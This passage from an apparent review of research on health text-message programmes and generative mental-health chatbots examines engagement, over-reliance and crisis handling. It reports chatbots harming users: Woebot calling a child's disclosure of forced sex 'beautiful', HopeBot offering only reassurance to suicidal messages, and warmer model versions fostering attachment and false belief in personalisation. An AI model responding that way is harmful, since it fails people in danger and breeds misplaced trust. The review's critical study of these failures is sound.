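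The randomised comparison gives a better idea of how much the texts could have helped. After 12 months, the groups that got texts were 2.2 points ahead of usual care. If the texts did nothing for silent patients, the whole gain came from the 47% who replied, and their gain would be 2.2 divided by 0.47, or a little under five points. On that estimate, more than two-thirds of the 15-point gap reflects what kind of people reply to texts. Consistent with this, silent patients had medicine on 55.9% of days, compared with 60.6% for patients who got no texts.

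In Shore-Plavec's analysis, 52% of patients whose texts included the chatbot replied, compared with 40% of those who got the plain reminder, yet the two groups had medicine on almost the same share of days. This is weaker evidence than it appears that getting more replies doesn't help. Even if each extra person who replied had raised their share of days with medicine by 15 percentage points, the group's average would have risen by less than two points, a difference the trial could easily have missed.

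Shore-Plavec and colleagues claim in their title that engagement "improves" adherence, but they acknowledge they can't show that engagement caused better adherence. One member of the team co-founded the company that built the chatbot.

Few trials deal with this problem properly. *User engagement in clinical trials of digital mental health interventions* reviewed 184 articles and found only 19 that estimated the programme's effect while taking use into account. Just two used a method that preserves the protection of randomisation by estimating the effect on people who would use the programme if offered it. The calculation above for patients who replied is a crude version of that method. Simpler comparisons between heavy and light users give inconsistent results; in the studies listed in *Effect of Engagement With Digital Interventions on Mental Health Outcomes*, people who completed more modules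 only sometimes improved more.

### Limbic Care: more use, no more relief

To test whether holding people's attention helps, researchers need to randomly assign people to something more engaging and see whether they get better. McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues did this with Limbic Care in *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (2026). The team included researchers at Limbic.

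Researchers recruited 540 American adults with raised anxiety or depression scores through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. For six weeks, 322 had access to the Limbic Care app and 218 to a digital workbook. Both taught the same techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps people change unhelpful thoughts and habits, and let people choose a course on worry, low mood or sleep. The workbook had text, pictures and blank boxes to fill in. The app led people through the exercises in conversation, let them talk freely about their feelings and offered "guided sessions" modelled on meetings with a therapist. Separate software checked what users wrote for signs of crisis and screened the language model's replies.

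The researchers suggested using the material four times a week. They paid participants for completing weekly surveys but not for using the app or workbook. They excluded nine people in the workbook group from the analysis because they had been exposed to both versions.

| Outcome | Limbic Care | Workbook |
|---|---|---|
| Times opened over six weeks | 9.6 | 3.9 |
| Minutes of use over six weeks | 60.7 | 15.9 |
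| Times opened in week 1 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| Times opened in week 6 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Average fall in anxiety score (scale 0 to 21) | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Average fall in depression score (scale 0 to 27) | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| People reporting any adverse event | 37.0% | 38.3% |

People opened the app 2.4 times as often as the workbook and used it for 3.8 times as long, although a tenth of the workbook group printed their copies, and the researchers couldn't track how they used them. Use of the app also declined more slowly than use of the workbook, but by the sixth week people were opening the app only about once a week, a quarter as often as the researchers had suggested.

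The extra use brought no greater relief from anxiety or depression, and no measurable advantage in sleep or daily functioning. Limbic staff also wrote the workbook, which McFadyen and colleagues acknowledge as a possible source of bias. But it would more likely have favoured the app, so the lack of a difference is fairly convincing.

When planning the trial, the researchers expected the app to do better than it did. Among 240 patients in the National Health Service's talking-therapy programme, they had found that anxiety fell by about 0.8 points more in those who had installed Limbic Care than in those who had never logged in. In the trial, which assigned the app at random, the confidence interval for the difference in anxiety extended at most about three-quarters of a point in either direction. The comparisons aren't identical, since the earlier patients were also seeing therapists and those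 without the app had no special workbook. Even so, we would expect the advantage to disappear under randomisation if more motivated patients had been more likely to install the app.

It's also unclear whether either version helped. The researchers chose people with high scores, and some of them were probably having an unusually bad week and would have improved anyway. McFadyen and colleagues argue that scores fell more than is typical for people on waiting lists, and that those who spent longer with either version improved faster. But the waiting-list figures come from other trials with different participants, and the link with time spent has the same weakness as the replies in Nudge. Sixteen minutes with a workbook over six weeks seems unlikely to explain a three-point fall in anxiety.

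Within the app group, people who completed more guided sessions had larger falls in anxiety. The researchers suggest that steering users towards those sessions might turn extra use into better health. This is worth testing, but the people who chose the sessions may have been more motivated from the start. A trial would need to randomly give some users the guided sessions and others only the rest of the app.

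The safety results were reassuring but limited. The researchers asked participants every week about new physical or mental health problems. The two groups reported them at similar rates, and none was serious. Of the 190 events in the app group, only one was a complaint about the app, for failing to relieve stress at work. The paper gives this as 0.05%, but one in 190 is about 0.5%.

McFadyen and colleagues excluded people who said they were at risk of harming themselves or others, heavy drinkers, frequent drug users and anyone whose psychiatric medication had recently changed, so the results may not apply to these groups. Participants who used the app came to trust AI wellbeing apps more, though their symptoms improved no more than those of people with a workbook.

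### From too little use to too much

Use of other generative agents has varied widely. *Supporting Student Mental Health With the Safespace Generative AI Chatbot* (Pinna, Galletta and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot offered to 100 students through a Swiss university's counselling service. Forty-two completed the first survey, and only 20 used the chatbot enough to be included in the analysis. To protect privacy, the team collected no email addresses, so it could not send reminders. Counsellors did not offer the chatbot to students they considered at high risk. Students with more depressive symptoms seem to have had about twice as many sessions each as the others, the opposite of what happened with the depression apps, but there were only eight of them.

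Users of Therabot, by contrast, spent about six hours on average with the agent, six times as long as Limbic Care's users. Dartmouth quotes Nicholas Jacobson, the study's senior author, as saying the improvements were comparable to those reported for ordinary outpatient therapy. These results don't show that the extra hours made the difference, because the trials recruited different people, and Therabot's control group had no access to the agent, whereas Limbic Care's had a workbook with the same exercises.

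People's use of generative agents varies widely around these averages. In the Limbic Care trial, the standard deviation of time spent was 69 minutes, larger than the average of 61, which means that some people used the app far more than most. A message programme can't produce this pattern. Everyone who stayed with txt2stop, the British stop-smoking service, was due to get about 250 scheduled texts over seven months. Someone who wanted company at three in the morning could text "crave", but would get only one prewritten message. A generative agent keeps replying for as long as the person keeps typing. Students used Safespace most early in the morning and late at night, when friends and counsellors may not be available. Using an agent at those hours could help someone on a bad night, but it could be harmful if it regularly replaces sleep.

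Someone who talks to an agent for hours every night would improve its engagement figures, but emotional dependence is a particular concern among heavy users. Researchers may also remove these users' longest conversations from the data. McFadyen and colleagues discarded app sessions of 93 minutes or more, about 2% of the total, because they assumed people had left the app open. Some probably had, but session length alone can't show whether someone forgot to close the app or was unable to stop talking.

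## Do people come to rely on them too much?

People rely too much on a health tool when they trust or need it more than its performance warrants and lose a skill, other help or some safety as a result. Someone who takes a tablet only when the phone buzzes may miss doses once the messages stop. Someone who thinks a nurse reads every reply may wait too long to call a doctor. Someone who feels that the sender cares may grow attached to software. The big message trials provide little evidence on these problems because they were designed to test whether the messages worked. Researchers have studied attachment to generative agents more closely.

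### When the reminder replaces the habit

A habit is a learned link between a cue and an action. People who always take a tablet after brushing their teeth may eventually do it without thinking, because brushing has become the cue. A reminder can get people to take the tablet just as often, but then the cue is the phone's buzz, and the habit may not last once the reminders stop.

*Beyond self-tracking and reminders* (Stawarz, Cox and Blandford, 2015) compared different cues in a four-week study. Reminders helped people repeat a new behaviour but made it harder for the behaviour to become automatic, while cues from events in the person's day made it more automatic. Most of the 115 apps the paper also reviewed, all marketed for building habits, offered reminders and self-tracking but little help in choosing an event as a cue.

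In *Don't Kick the Habit*, Renfree, Harrison and colleagues (2016) studied what happens when people give up such an app. They interviewed 16 current or former users of Lift, which sends reminders and counts "streaks", the days in a row that someone has done a task. Most said that Lift had helped them change something. One had prayed daily for about 340 days, partly to keep the streak going. But all 16 had stopped using the app at some point, and several said that their new behaviours then lapsed too, including one who was between jobs and said that "it all kind of collapsed".

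A stressful month can make someone stop both using the app and exercising, so these interviews can't show how much losing the app mattered. One participant, however, said they first stopped opening Lift because they were failing at some tasks and didn't want to face it, and then let the other tasks go too. People had most success with small, specific tasks, such as five push-ups, and often attached them to something they already did every day. Even a real habit may not last, since some studies have found that habits weaken over time (Gardner, 2024, *What is habit and how can it be used*).

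The main results of txt2stop, safetxt and Nudge include no measure of how automatic a behaviour became. Researchers also tended to check results before the messages had stopped. The txt2stop programme ran for 31 weeks, but researchers tested at six months whether smokers had quit, with about a month of texts still to come. Safetxt's messages and follow-up both lasted a year.

The Nudge trial, which texted patients only when a refill was late, offers a hint of reliance. If the reminders had built a habit, the share of days on which texted patients had medicine should have grown, but it hardly changed over the year. Some patients may have learned to wait for the text before refilling, although the results also fit the simpler explanation that the texts just brought refills forward.

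A better test would stop the messages for a randomly chosen half of people who have had reminders for months, then compare the two halves with each other and with a group that had never had reminders. If people who lost their reminders did about as well as the group that never had them, they had lost only the help the messages gave. If they did worse than that group, the messages had left them less able to manage alone.

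A generative agent could reduce this problem by asking what someone already does each morning, suggesting that they take the tablet then, and sending fewer reminders over time. It could instead do all the remembering and planning itself, which many people would find easier, but they would learn nothing from it.

### Believing that someone is watching

Someone read patients' replies in WelTel, the Kenyan HIV programme, whereas patients in Nudge were texting with software. The two services look much the same on a phone, so a patient could easily expect a nurse's attention from a programme that has no nurse.

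Researchers have suggested that texts could falsely reassure heart patients, and have offered a similar reason why the Swedish drinking app may have backfired. Neither suggestion rests on a direct measurement. Researchers could ask participants who they think reads their replies, and compare how long people with and without the messages wait to seek help after noticing a symptom. The main outcomes of txt2stop, safetxt and Nudge included neither measure. In Nudge, hospital admission rates were similar with and without texts, which is mildly reassuring, but a text about a late refill gives people little reason to think that anyone is monitoring their heart.

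People seem to overestimate what a friendly generative agent knows about them. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had British adults talk to warmer or colder versions of the same language model for four weeks. Only some versions could draw on the person's earlier chats. Among the versions that could not, people rated the warmer ones as more personalised than the colder ones, by 13 points on a 100-point scale. Someone who mentions chest pain to a friendly agent on Monday might wrongly assume on Thursday that it will take the pain into account.

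Participants also relied slightly more on the warmer versions. They scored 2.7 points higher on a measure of how much they wanted to discuss problems with the system between sessions or act on its advice. Yet they rated the warmer versions no more helpful. Ratings are a poor test of whether advice is good, but it's a bad sign if people rely on a system more without finding it more useful. The trial did not report whether anyone put off seeing a doctor.

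### Feeling that someone cares

The WelTel patients who felt that "someone cares" were hearing from a real nurse, and the feeling may have helped them. A patient who expects the nurse to notice may feel more obliged to keep in touch and less embarrassed about reporting a problem. The first WelTel trial's results fit this idea, but the two later trials found no effect on whether patients stayed in care.

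Another Kenyan trial added "we care about you" to some of its automated reminders, but these worked no better than plain ones. This suggests that WelTel's benefit came from the attention of somebody who could act, although the two programmes differed in other ways too. Feeling cared for was not a main outcome in the large text trials, so their results don't show how many people felt cared for or whether those people did better.

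UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned 296 first-semester university students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks: texting an unfamiliar fellow student, chatting with a generative agent called Sam, or writing a one-sentence journal entry. The researchers designed Sam to be an ideal supportive friend, and it expressed more empathy than the human partners did.

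Only the students who texted another person became less lonely. Their loneliness fell by about 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Chatting with Sam, the chatbot, reduced loneliness no more than journaling did, though students reported less negative mood after chatting than after journaling. Ruo-Ning Li, the lead author, suggests that people also need to give support, which a chatbot doesn't need. Students responded more warmly to human partners than to Sam, but the trial wasn't designed to test whether this reduced their loneliness. Another possible explanation is that they could eventually meet a fellow student in person.

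### A month with a chatbot

OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran one of the first large trials of emotional dependence on a generative agent, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked, which made nine groups.

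On average, people used ChatGPT for 5.3 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours over the month. The differences between the groups were very small. For the same amount of use, people with either voice scored 0.03 or 0.04 points lower on a four-point loneliness scale than people who typed. They also scored 0.07 to 0.11 points lower on a five-point scale of emotional dependence, which covered feelings such as distress at being separated from the chatbot. People who discussed personal topics were 0.03 points lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but 0.06 points less dependent. Because the voices also led people to talk for longer, comparing people with the same amount of use loses some of the protection randomisation gives against other differences between the groups.

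The most worrying finding was that people who used ChatGPT for longer ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But they chose how long to use it, and although Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, that doesn't account for later events. Someone whose relationship broke down in the second week, for example, might have turned to ChatGPT because they had become lonelier.

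The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Average loneliness and socialising both fell very slightly, but the researchers note that holidays or the time of year could explain this. Most participants had never used a companion chatbot, and after a week their average dependence score was only 1.45 on a scale that starts at 1. The trial therefore provides little evidence about people who are already strongly attached to a chatbot.

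Kirk's team tested whether an agent's warmth causes attachment. They randomly assigned 2,028 adults to one of five versions of an open model, Llama 3.1, and each person talked to theirs for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers made the versions by adding or subtracting a "steering vector", a fixed pattern of numbers that shifts the model's internal activity. This made its replies more or less like those of someone seeking a friendship. The warmer versions joked, expressed emotions and claimed to have had experiences of their own.

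At first, people rated the warmer versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the colder ones, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to four points. Attachment didn't fade in the same way. People with warmer versions felt six points sadder on average when conversations ended, and by the end of the month they were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. The estimated difference in emotional health between them and people with colder versions was zero, with an interval from 0.05 standard deviations worse to 0.05 better, and there was no clear difference in loneliness or social connection.

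Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who came to like the agent less but miss it more, which they treated as a sign of dependency forming. About 23% of participants fitted this pattern. The number needed to harm was 23 for warmer versions compared with colder ones, meaning one additional person showed the pattern for every 23 who used a warmer version. It was 11 for warm, emotional conversations compared with cold, political ones.

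These figures are less alarming than they sound. They describe a trend in questionnaire answers over four weeks, which a person could show without any disruption to their life. The researchers also used a one-sided test, which looks only for an increase. A standard two-sided test would have put the result for warmth at the usual threshold for significance.

Moderately warm versions produced the most attachment, while the warmest put some people off. The team estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was already a little more than halfway from neutral to the level of warmth that produced the most attachment. Designers who pick whichever version people like best after one conversation would tend to choose a warm one, because warmth appeals most at the start.

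A smaller trial gives less cause for concern. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 183 people to chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or on people's relationships. Four weeks after the study, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

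Short trials and general samples are unlikely to include many people with severe dependence, who appear mainly in news reports. Chung and colleagues reviewed those reports and counted a person as emotionally dependent if an article described prolonged use that suggested reliance on a chatbot for support or companionship. They based this judgement on journalists' accounts, without examining the people described.

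### Two weeks without one

Researchers can learn what long-standing chatbot users may have lost by taking the chatbot away, much as they could stop a reminder programme to see whether people had come to need it. Trials that give people a chatbot instead show what happens when they start using one. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, randomly assigning about half to stop for two weeks and the rest for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked whether people had used their ChatGPT accounts on other devices.

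People who stopped for two weeks became less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations (p = 0.03). This is a small change, enough to move a person from the middle of the group to a point where about 54% of the others were lonelier. They also saw more people in person and felt better supported. Two weeks after the experiment, they were still less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.16 standard deviations. Their general wellbeing and mood didn't clearly change.

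Few of these people had treated ChatGPT as a friend. Some 84% used it mostly for productivity, and only about 3% of the conversations collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. When asked how their social lives had changed, about 8% of those who stopped using it for two weeks said they had turned to other people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas. Health agents could also replace some contact with other people. Someone who asks an agent about a rash may get a good answer but miss a conversation with a sister or a pharmacist.

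Zhao and colleagues found that two weeks after their study, people who had given up AI for longer felt more competent and more in control of their lives. This could mean that constant help had reduced their confidence, or that they were proud of managing without AI. The study did not test participants' skills.

The study needs to be replicated, because everyone knew which group they were in, and people who have agreed to give up AI may expect to become more sociable. The two-week group could earn $80 for complying, compared with $5.71 for the one-day group, which may be why more of them completed the final survey (86% compared with 74%). The effect on loneliness was about the same size after the researchers corrected for these dropouts. It was larger among people who had had their accounts for longer, but no larger among those who had used AI for more minutes a day, which doesn't fit a simple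 account in which every extra minute does harm.

### Does the loneliness come first?

*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, which found that 33% had used AI as a companion. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. The researchers said they could not tell whether young people turned to AI because they were lonely, whether AI had changed their social lives, or whether something else explained the link.

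Such a link can easily arise even if AI companions have no effect on loneliness. Suppose, as an invented example, that 300 of 1,000 young people are lonely, and half of them try an AI companion because of it. Of the 700 who aren't lonely, a quarter try one out of curiosity. That makes 325 users, about the same share as in the survey. Among the users, 150 of 325 are lonely, or 46%. Among everyone else, 150 of 675 are lonely, or 22%. Users are about twice as likely to be lonely because lonely people were more likely to try a companion in the first place.

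A third factor could produce the same pattern. Gallup found that young people without a trusted adult outside the family were especially likely to lack friendships of any kind. A teenager in that position might be lonely and also have nobody but a chatbot to ask for advice.

Studies that follow the same people over time can show which change came first. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for a year. On a broad measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use social chatbots more, but using chatbots did not clearly lead to feeling less connected. On a single question about emotional isolation, which is a weaker measure, increased chatbot use did predict more loneliness later. Folk and Dunn describe their analysis as exploratory and advise caution.

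*Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained use of AI companions predicted lower wellbeing over about a year among Character.AI users. Only 439 of the 1,182 people who answered the first survey answered the second. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but no correction can fully make up for losing nearly two-thirds of the participants. Even when the order of events is clear, something else, such as a slow decline in health, could lead first to more chatbot use and later to lower wellbeing.

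### When relying on a tool makes sense

Relying on a reminder can be as harmless as relying on glasses. If a daily text gets someone to take a tablet that prevents strokes, it hardly matters whether they would remember without it, as long as the texts keep coming. Needing a reminder for life may be acceptable if the medicine is also for life. Renfree's findings are then a reason to keep a reminder service running or end it gradually, not to withhold it.

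The same argument applies to company. In an experiment reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues (2026) found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as interacting with another person. This seems to conflict with the student trial, where two weeks of students chatting to Sam did not reduce their loneliness. Both results could be right if the relief is brief, though even brief relief can be worth having on a bad night. Kirk's team found a similar pattern with mood, which improved more after people talked to a warmer version, but that benefit shrank over the month.

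Much depends on what company the person would otherwise have. The students in the UBC trial were surrounded by other new students, so the researchers could pair them up. Elizabeth Dunn, the trial's senior author, says AI companions might be valuable for more isolated people, such as some older adults. A housebound widower may have nobody to text, so the fair comparison for him is between the agent and no company.

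However, isolated people may also be more vulnerable. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower wellbeing among people with small social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions. This association has the same problem as Gallup's, since unhappy people with few friends have more reason to seek support from a machine. To settle this, researchers would have to offer an agent to a random half of a group of isolated people and follow both halves for many months, measuring loneliness and counting visits and phone calls. They would also need to study what happens when people lose the agent, because companies do withdraw these products, as Woebot's makers did in 2025.

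## What happens when someone writes back in distress?

Someone who gets a daily health text can reply with anything, including a message that they want to die. What happens next depends on whether the service detects the distress and whether anyone is free to act on it. Automated message programmes recognise very little of what people write. Generative agents can recognise far more, but some have so many users that finding people to act is harder than detecting the distress.

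### Where a reply goes

Suppose a man on a stop-smoking programme texts "cant cope, dont want to be here". If the programme, like SMS Turkey, has no inbox, nobody will see the message. His phone may still show it as sent, so he may not realise that nobody will read it.

Designers can use an automatic reply to explain that nobody monitors the number and tell people whom to call in an emergency. This is honest and easy to set up, but someone in distress then has to ask for help a second time, when asking once may already have been hard. If the same reply follows every text, they may also have learned to ignore it.

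Keyword rules work better when people use the expected word. The txt2stop programme responded to "crave" and "lapse", but the man's message contains neither, and a rule matching "suicide" would miss it too. A rule matching "cope" would catch it, along with messages from many smokers who are just having a bad day without cigarettes. Even if designers include common misspellings of each keyword, they can't list every way of saying that life has become unbearable.

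A person would probably understand the message, but might not read it in time. In WelTel, the Kenyan HIV programme, patients had two days to answer the weekly text before a clinician phoned. That is reasonable for someone having trouble with their medication, but much too slow for the man on Saturday night. Round-the-clock staffing removes most of the delay, but means paying staff to wait for messages that rarely come. The staff also need to know who the man is and where to send help.

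### A nurse at the other end

Texting a nurse can work well when the likely problems are few and easy to describe. Circumcision reduces a man's risk of catching HIV from women. Nearly all men heal without trouble, but guidelines in Zimbabwe strongly suggest three check-ups afterwards. *Usability and acceptability of a two-way texting intervention for post-operative follow-up* (Feldacker, Holeman and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial in which about half of 721 men got texts instead of routine visits.

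At eight every morning for 13 days, software texted these men to ask whether they had any bleeding, swelling, pus, pain, redness or opening of the wound. They answered 0 for no or 1 for yes. If a man answered 1, a nurse took over. According to the trial's protocol, *Reducing provider workload while preserving patient safety via a two-way texting intervention*, she used a script that she could change. She asked which symptoms he had, then told him to come to the clinic or offered to phone him. If he stopped answering, she sent a text telling him to seek care.

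More than 92% of the 362 men answered at least one daily text, though the share answering fell from about 70% on day two to half on day 13. They could have replied with a single digit, but they also sent over 1,200 messages in their own words, an average of more than three each. The nurse had only 30 phone conversations with them. The texts reduced the work of follow-up by 87% and saved more than $2 per patient, according to *Transitioning a digital health innovation from research to routine practice*.

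The trial found complications in 1.88% of the men who got texts and 0.84% of those with routine visits. The researchers think texting detected problems that routine care misses. They may be right, since programmes that actively look for complications find them in 5% to 7% of men, while routine reporting finds them in fewer than 2%. But the trial's difference is only about seven men versus three, which could easily be due to chance. Texting might also have caused some complications, for example by telling the men to remove their own bandages on day two. The trial is therefore stronger evidence that the nurse didn't miss many problems than that she found more than routine visits would have.

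*Expanding the Evidence on the Safety and Efficiency of 2-Way Text Messaging* describes a larger South African trial that repeated the comparison in cities and rural areas. When clinics there later offered texting as part of ordinary care, fewer than half of clients chose it (2,856 of 6,842), according to *Strengthening evidence for text-based telehealth in post-operative care*.

### When there are too few people to call

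Keheala, a Kenyan service for people with tuberculosis, follows up when patients don't respond. Treatment takes about six months, and stopping early can bring the disease back in a drug-resistant form. *Digital Health Support in Treatment for Tuberculosis* (Yoeli, Rathauser et al., 2019) reports a trial of the service in 17 Nairobi clinics. Each day, patients got a text asking them to confirm that they had taken their medicine. If they didn't confirm, they got two more texts an hour apart, then messages and phone calls from people who had completed tuberculosis treatment themselves. If they still didn't respond, the service notified their clinic.

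Of the 569 patients with Keheala, 24 (4.2%) died, were still infected after five months or dropped out of treatment, compared with 70 of the 535 without it (13.1%). About 11 people would need to receive the service to prevent one such outcome, which is an unusually large benefit for a message programme. The calls may not explain the whole difference, because patients also got motivational texts and could compete for a place in a "winner's circle".

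A second trial, from 2018 to 2020, enrolled more than 15,000 patients through 902 clinics. *Policy Optimization for Personalized Interventions in Behavioral Health* (Baek, Boutilier and colleagues, 2023) analysed records from 3,594 patients who had the full service. On an average day, 210 of them had been silent for at least two days and were due a phone call, but staff made only about 26 calls. If staff chose people from the list at random, a patient who stayed silent would wait about eight days for a call, in addition to the first two days of silence.

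Choosing more carefully which patients to call could make up for some of the shortage. In a simulation based on the trial's data, patients confirmed their treatment 54% of the time with no calls and 62% with 26 calls a day to randomly chosen people on the list. When an algorithm picked the patients a call seemed likely to help most over the rest of their treatment, 12 calls a day were enough to reach 62%. These are rates of confirmation, though, and patients can confirm taking a tablet when they haven't.

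*Randomized Controlled Trials of Service Interventions* (Boutilier, Jónasson and colleagues, 2024) models this problem as a queue. Patients join the queue when they stop doing what they should, and a call from staff makes them more likely to start again. Staff can reach patients quickly when there are few of them, but beyond a certain number, each additional patient makes the others wait longer, so the average benefit falls. A larger trial can therefore be less likely to detect a benefit. The usual calculation of how many people a trial needs doesn't account for this, because it assumes that the effect stays the same size. The average benefit can also fall when a health service expands a successful programme without hiring more staff.

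Their examples of services that depend on staff include HeartStrong, an American programme for heart attack survivors that combined electronic pill bottles, lottery prizes and help from staff. Its trial found no benefit. A later analysis found that limited capacity affected how soon staff contacted patients who had stopped taking their medicine, and that patients contacted quickly were more likely to start again. Those patients may have differed in other ways, and Boutilier and colleagues do not claim that delays explain the trial's result.

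A Chinese trial with 2,686 tuberculosis patients also suggests that detecting a problem isn't enough. *Digital adherence technologies to improve tuberculosis treatment outcomes in China* reports that digital monitoring cut missed doses by 57% to 64%, depending on the measure, but had no effect on deaths, treatment failure or dropping out. The researchers suggest that information about missed doses arrived too late, and that care did not change when monthly reviews revealed them. Keheala's first result is far from typical of digital tuberculosis support. Across 56 studies, *The impact of digital adherence technologies on treatment outcomes* found a small increase in treatment success (odds ratio 1.18, interval 1.06 to 1.33), which was not statistically significant in the randomised trials alone.

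### Texts after a suicide attempt

Some programmes deliberately text people at high risk. *SIAM (Suicide intervention assisted by messages)* (Berrouiguet, Alavi and colleagues, 2014) describes the development of a French programme for people who have recently been through a suicidal crisis. *A Mobile Text Message Intervention to Reduce Repeat Suicidal Episodes* (Larsen, Shand and colleagues, 2017) describes the design of an Australian programme called RAFT. SIAM adds texts to other care, while RAFT's texts can be used on their own. Both aim to prevent further self-harm and suicide by keeping people connected to support services after they leave hospital.

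In an early study, patients accepted SIAM well and the technology worked reliably. *Toward mHealth Brief Contact Interventions in Suicide Prevention* then looked in the SIAM trial for patients whom a text might have prompted to contact emergency services. Case reports like these can show that a text sometimes gets a person to ask for help, but not how often.

Success is also hard to define. The programmes are designed to reduce repeat visits to emergency departments, but a suicidal person who goes to one because of a text may be exactly the person they are meant to reach. If researchers counted only visits, they could mistake this benefit for harm. They therefore need to record why people came and whether they had already hurt themselves.

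### Sympathetic replies to the wrong problem

Scripted chatbots accept whatever people type, but their replies can be badly wrong. In December 2018, the BBC tested two of them, Woebot and Wysa, with messages a child in danger might send. One message said the writer was 12 and was being forced to have sex. Woebot replied that it was sorry, but that this showed how much the user cared about connection, which was "really kind of beautiful". Neither chatbot told the user to contact the emergency services.

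Somebody presumably wrote that reply for people with ordinary relationship troubles, and it would have been kind to them. The software failed by matching it to a disclosure of rape.

Current generative agents would be much less likely to make this mistake, because they can use the meaning of the whole message, but they can write fluently and still respond inadequately. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies of chatbots built for mental health. One of these chatbots, HopeBot, which screened people for depression, responded to simulated suicidal messages with general reassurance and did not direct the user to emergency care. HopeBot ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is far weaker than today's models, so we can't infer from its failure how often current agents would do the same.

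Many developers supplement the language model with a classifier, a separate program that scores messages for signs of danger. In one system, a worrying message bypassed ChatGPT and the user got a prewritten reply with details of crisis lines. A clinician can check the exact words of such a reply in advance, which is also the main advantage of a text programme. Another chatbot, Clare R, gave users details of crisis services and then blocked them from using the app. That prevents the chatbot from making things worse, but it also ends the conversation just after someone has revealed that they are in danger. Trials would have to show whether people then call the crisis line.

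Olisaeloka and colleagues found that most studies reported no human monitoring during chatbot use. Several had no detailed crisis plan beyond telling people to seek help elsewhere, and only two reported a formal process for monitoring adverse events. The reviewers point out that people may disclose suicidal thoughts more freely to a chatbot than to a person. If so, these services will receive disclosures that a doctor or friend would never have heard, which makes the lack of a plan more serious.

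### The staff behind Therabot

Therabot had the closest supervision of any chatbot in the review. In its trial, published in March 2025, Heinz and colleagues randomly assigned 210 American adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to four weeks of access to Therabot (106 people) or to a waiting list (104). Among people with depression, symptom scores fell by 6.1 points on a 27-point scale with Therabot and by 2.6 points on the waiting list. Anxiety and eating-disorder symptoms also improved more in the Therabot group. However, comparison with a waiting list tends to make a treatment look more effective, because people on the list know they are getting nothing.

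The researchers had trained Therabot on therapy conversations written and checked by experts, and a separate model screened users' messages for signs of a crisis. When it detected one, the app offered a button to call emergency services or a crisis line. Clinicians and researchers supervised all of Therabot's replies. They corrected inappropriate replies, such as medical advice, 13 times. They also contacted participants 15 times over safety concerns, including suicidal thoughts, even though the trial had excluded people who were actively suicidal when it began.

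Users sent an average of 260 messages each, or about 27,600 in all. If Therabot replied once to each message, staff had to correct about one reply in 2,100. That rate is low, but it amounts to 12 corrections for every 100 users. A service with a million similar users would need about 120,000 corrections in the same period.

Checking the replies would take much longer than correcting them. At ten seconds each, 27,600 replies would take about 77 hours to read. For a million users, the reading would take more than 700,000 hours. Olisaeloka and colleagues doubt that anyone could review every message outside a trial. But the trial tested Therabot together with its supervisors, so its safety record would not necessarily apply to a version without them.

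### Ten alerts among 125 people

A cheaper approach is to have software read everything and staff read only what it flags. Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, tried this with 125 American adults who had at least mild anxiety or depression. The researchers worked for Spring Health, which was developing the chatbot, and paid participants to use it for about an hour a week for two weeks. A classifier monitored the conversations for potential harm to the user, to others or from others. The team made the classifier highly sensitive because the chatbot was new.

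Ten participants (8%) triggered one alert each. Clinicians reviewed every flagged transcript within two hours and decided that nobody needed a phone call. Five alerts were for possible self-harm, but those participants had written about experiences such as panic attacks, the death of a loved one or feeling like a burden, and none had expressed suicidal thoughts.

This shows that a small team can keep up with alerts from a small group, but there may have been no real emergency to test whether the alerts would catch one. The researchers had excluded anyone with thoughts of suicide or self-harm in the previous two weeks, anyone with serious mental illness and anyone currently in therapy. The ten false alarms also don't show how many people the classifier missed. Clinicians would have to read conversations it had not flagged to find that out.

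Two hours is quick for a clinical service but could be too long for someone who has already taken an overdose. The workload would also grow quickly with more users. If 8% of a million users triggered an alert over two weeks, clinicians would have about 5,700 transcripts to review every day.

Other small pilots are even less informative. In *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, Tulbure, Spătaru and colleagues (2026) gave Romanian students a chatbot to use between group counselling sessions and reported no adverse events or inappropriate conversations. But they had excluded people with suicidal thoughts or a current psychiatric disorder, and the 17 students who completed the programme exchanged a median of 15 messages.

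### How common are these conversations?

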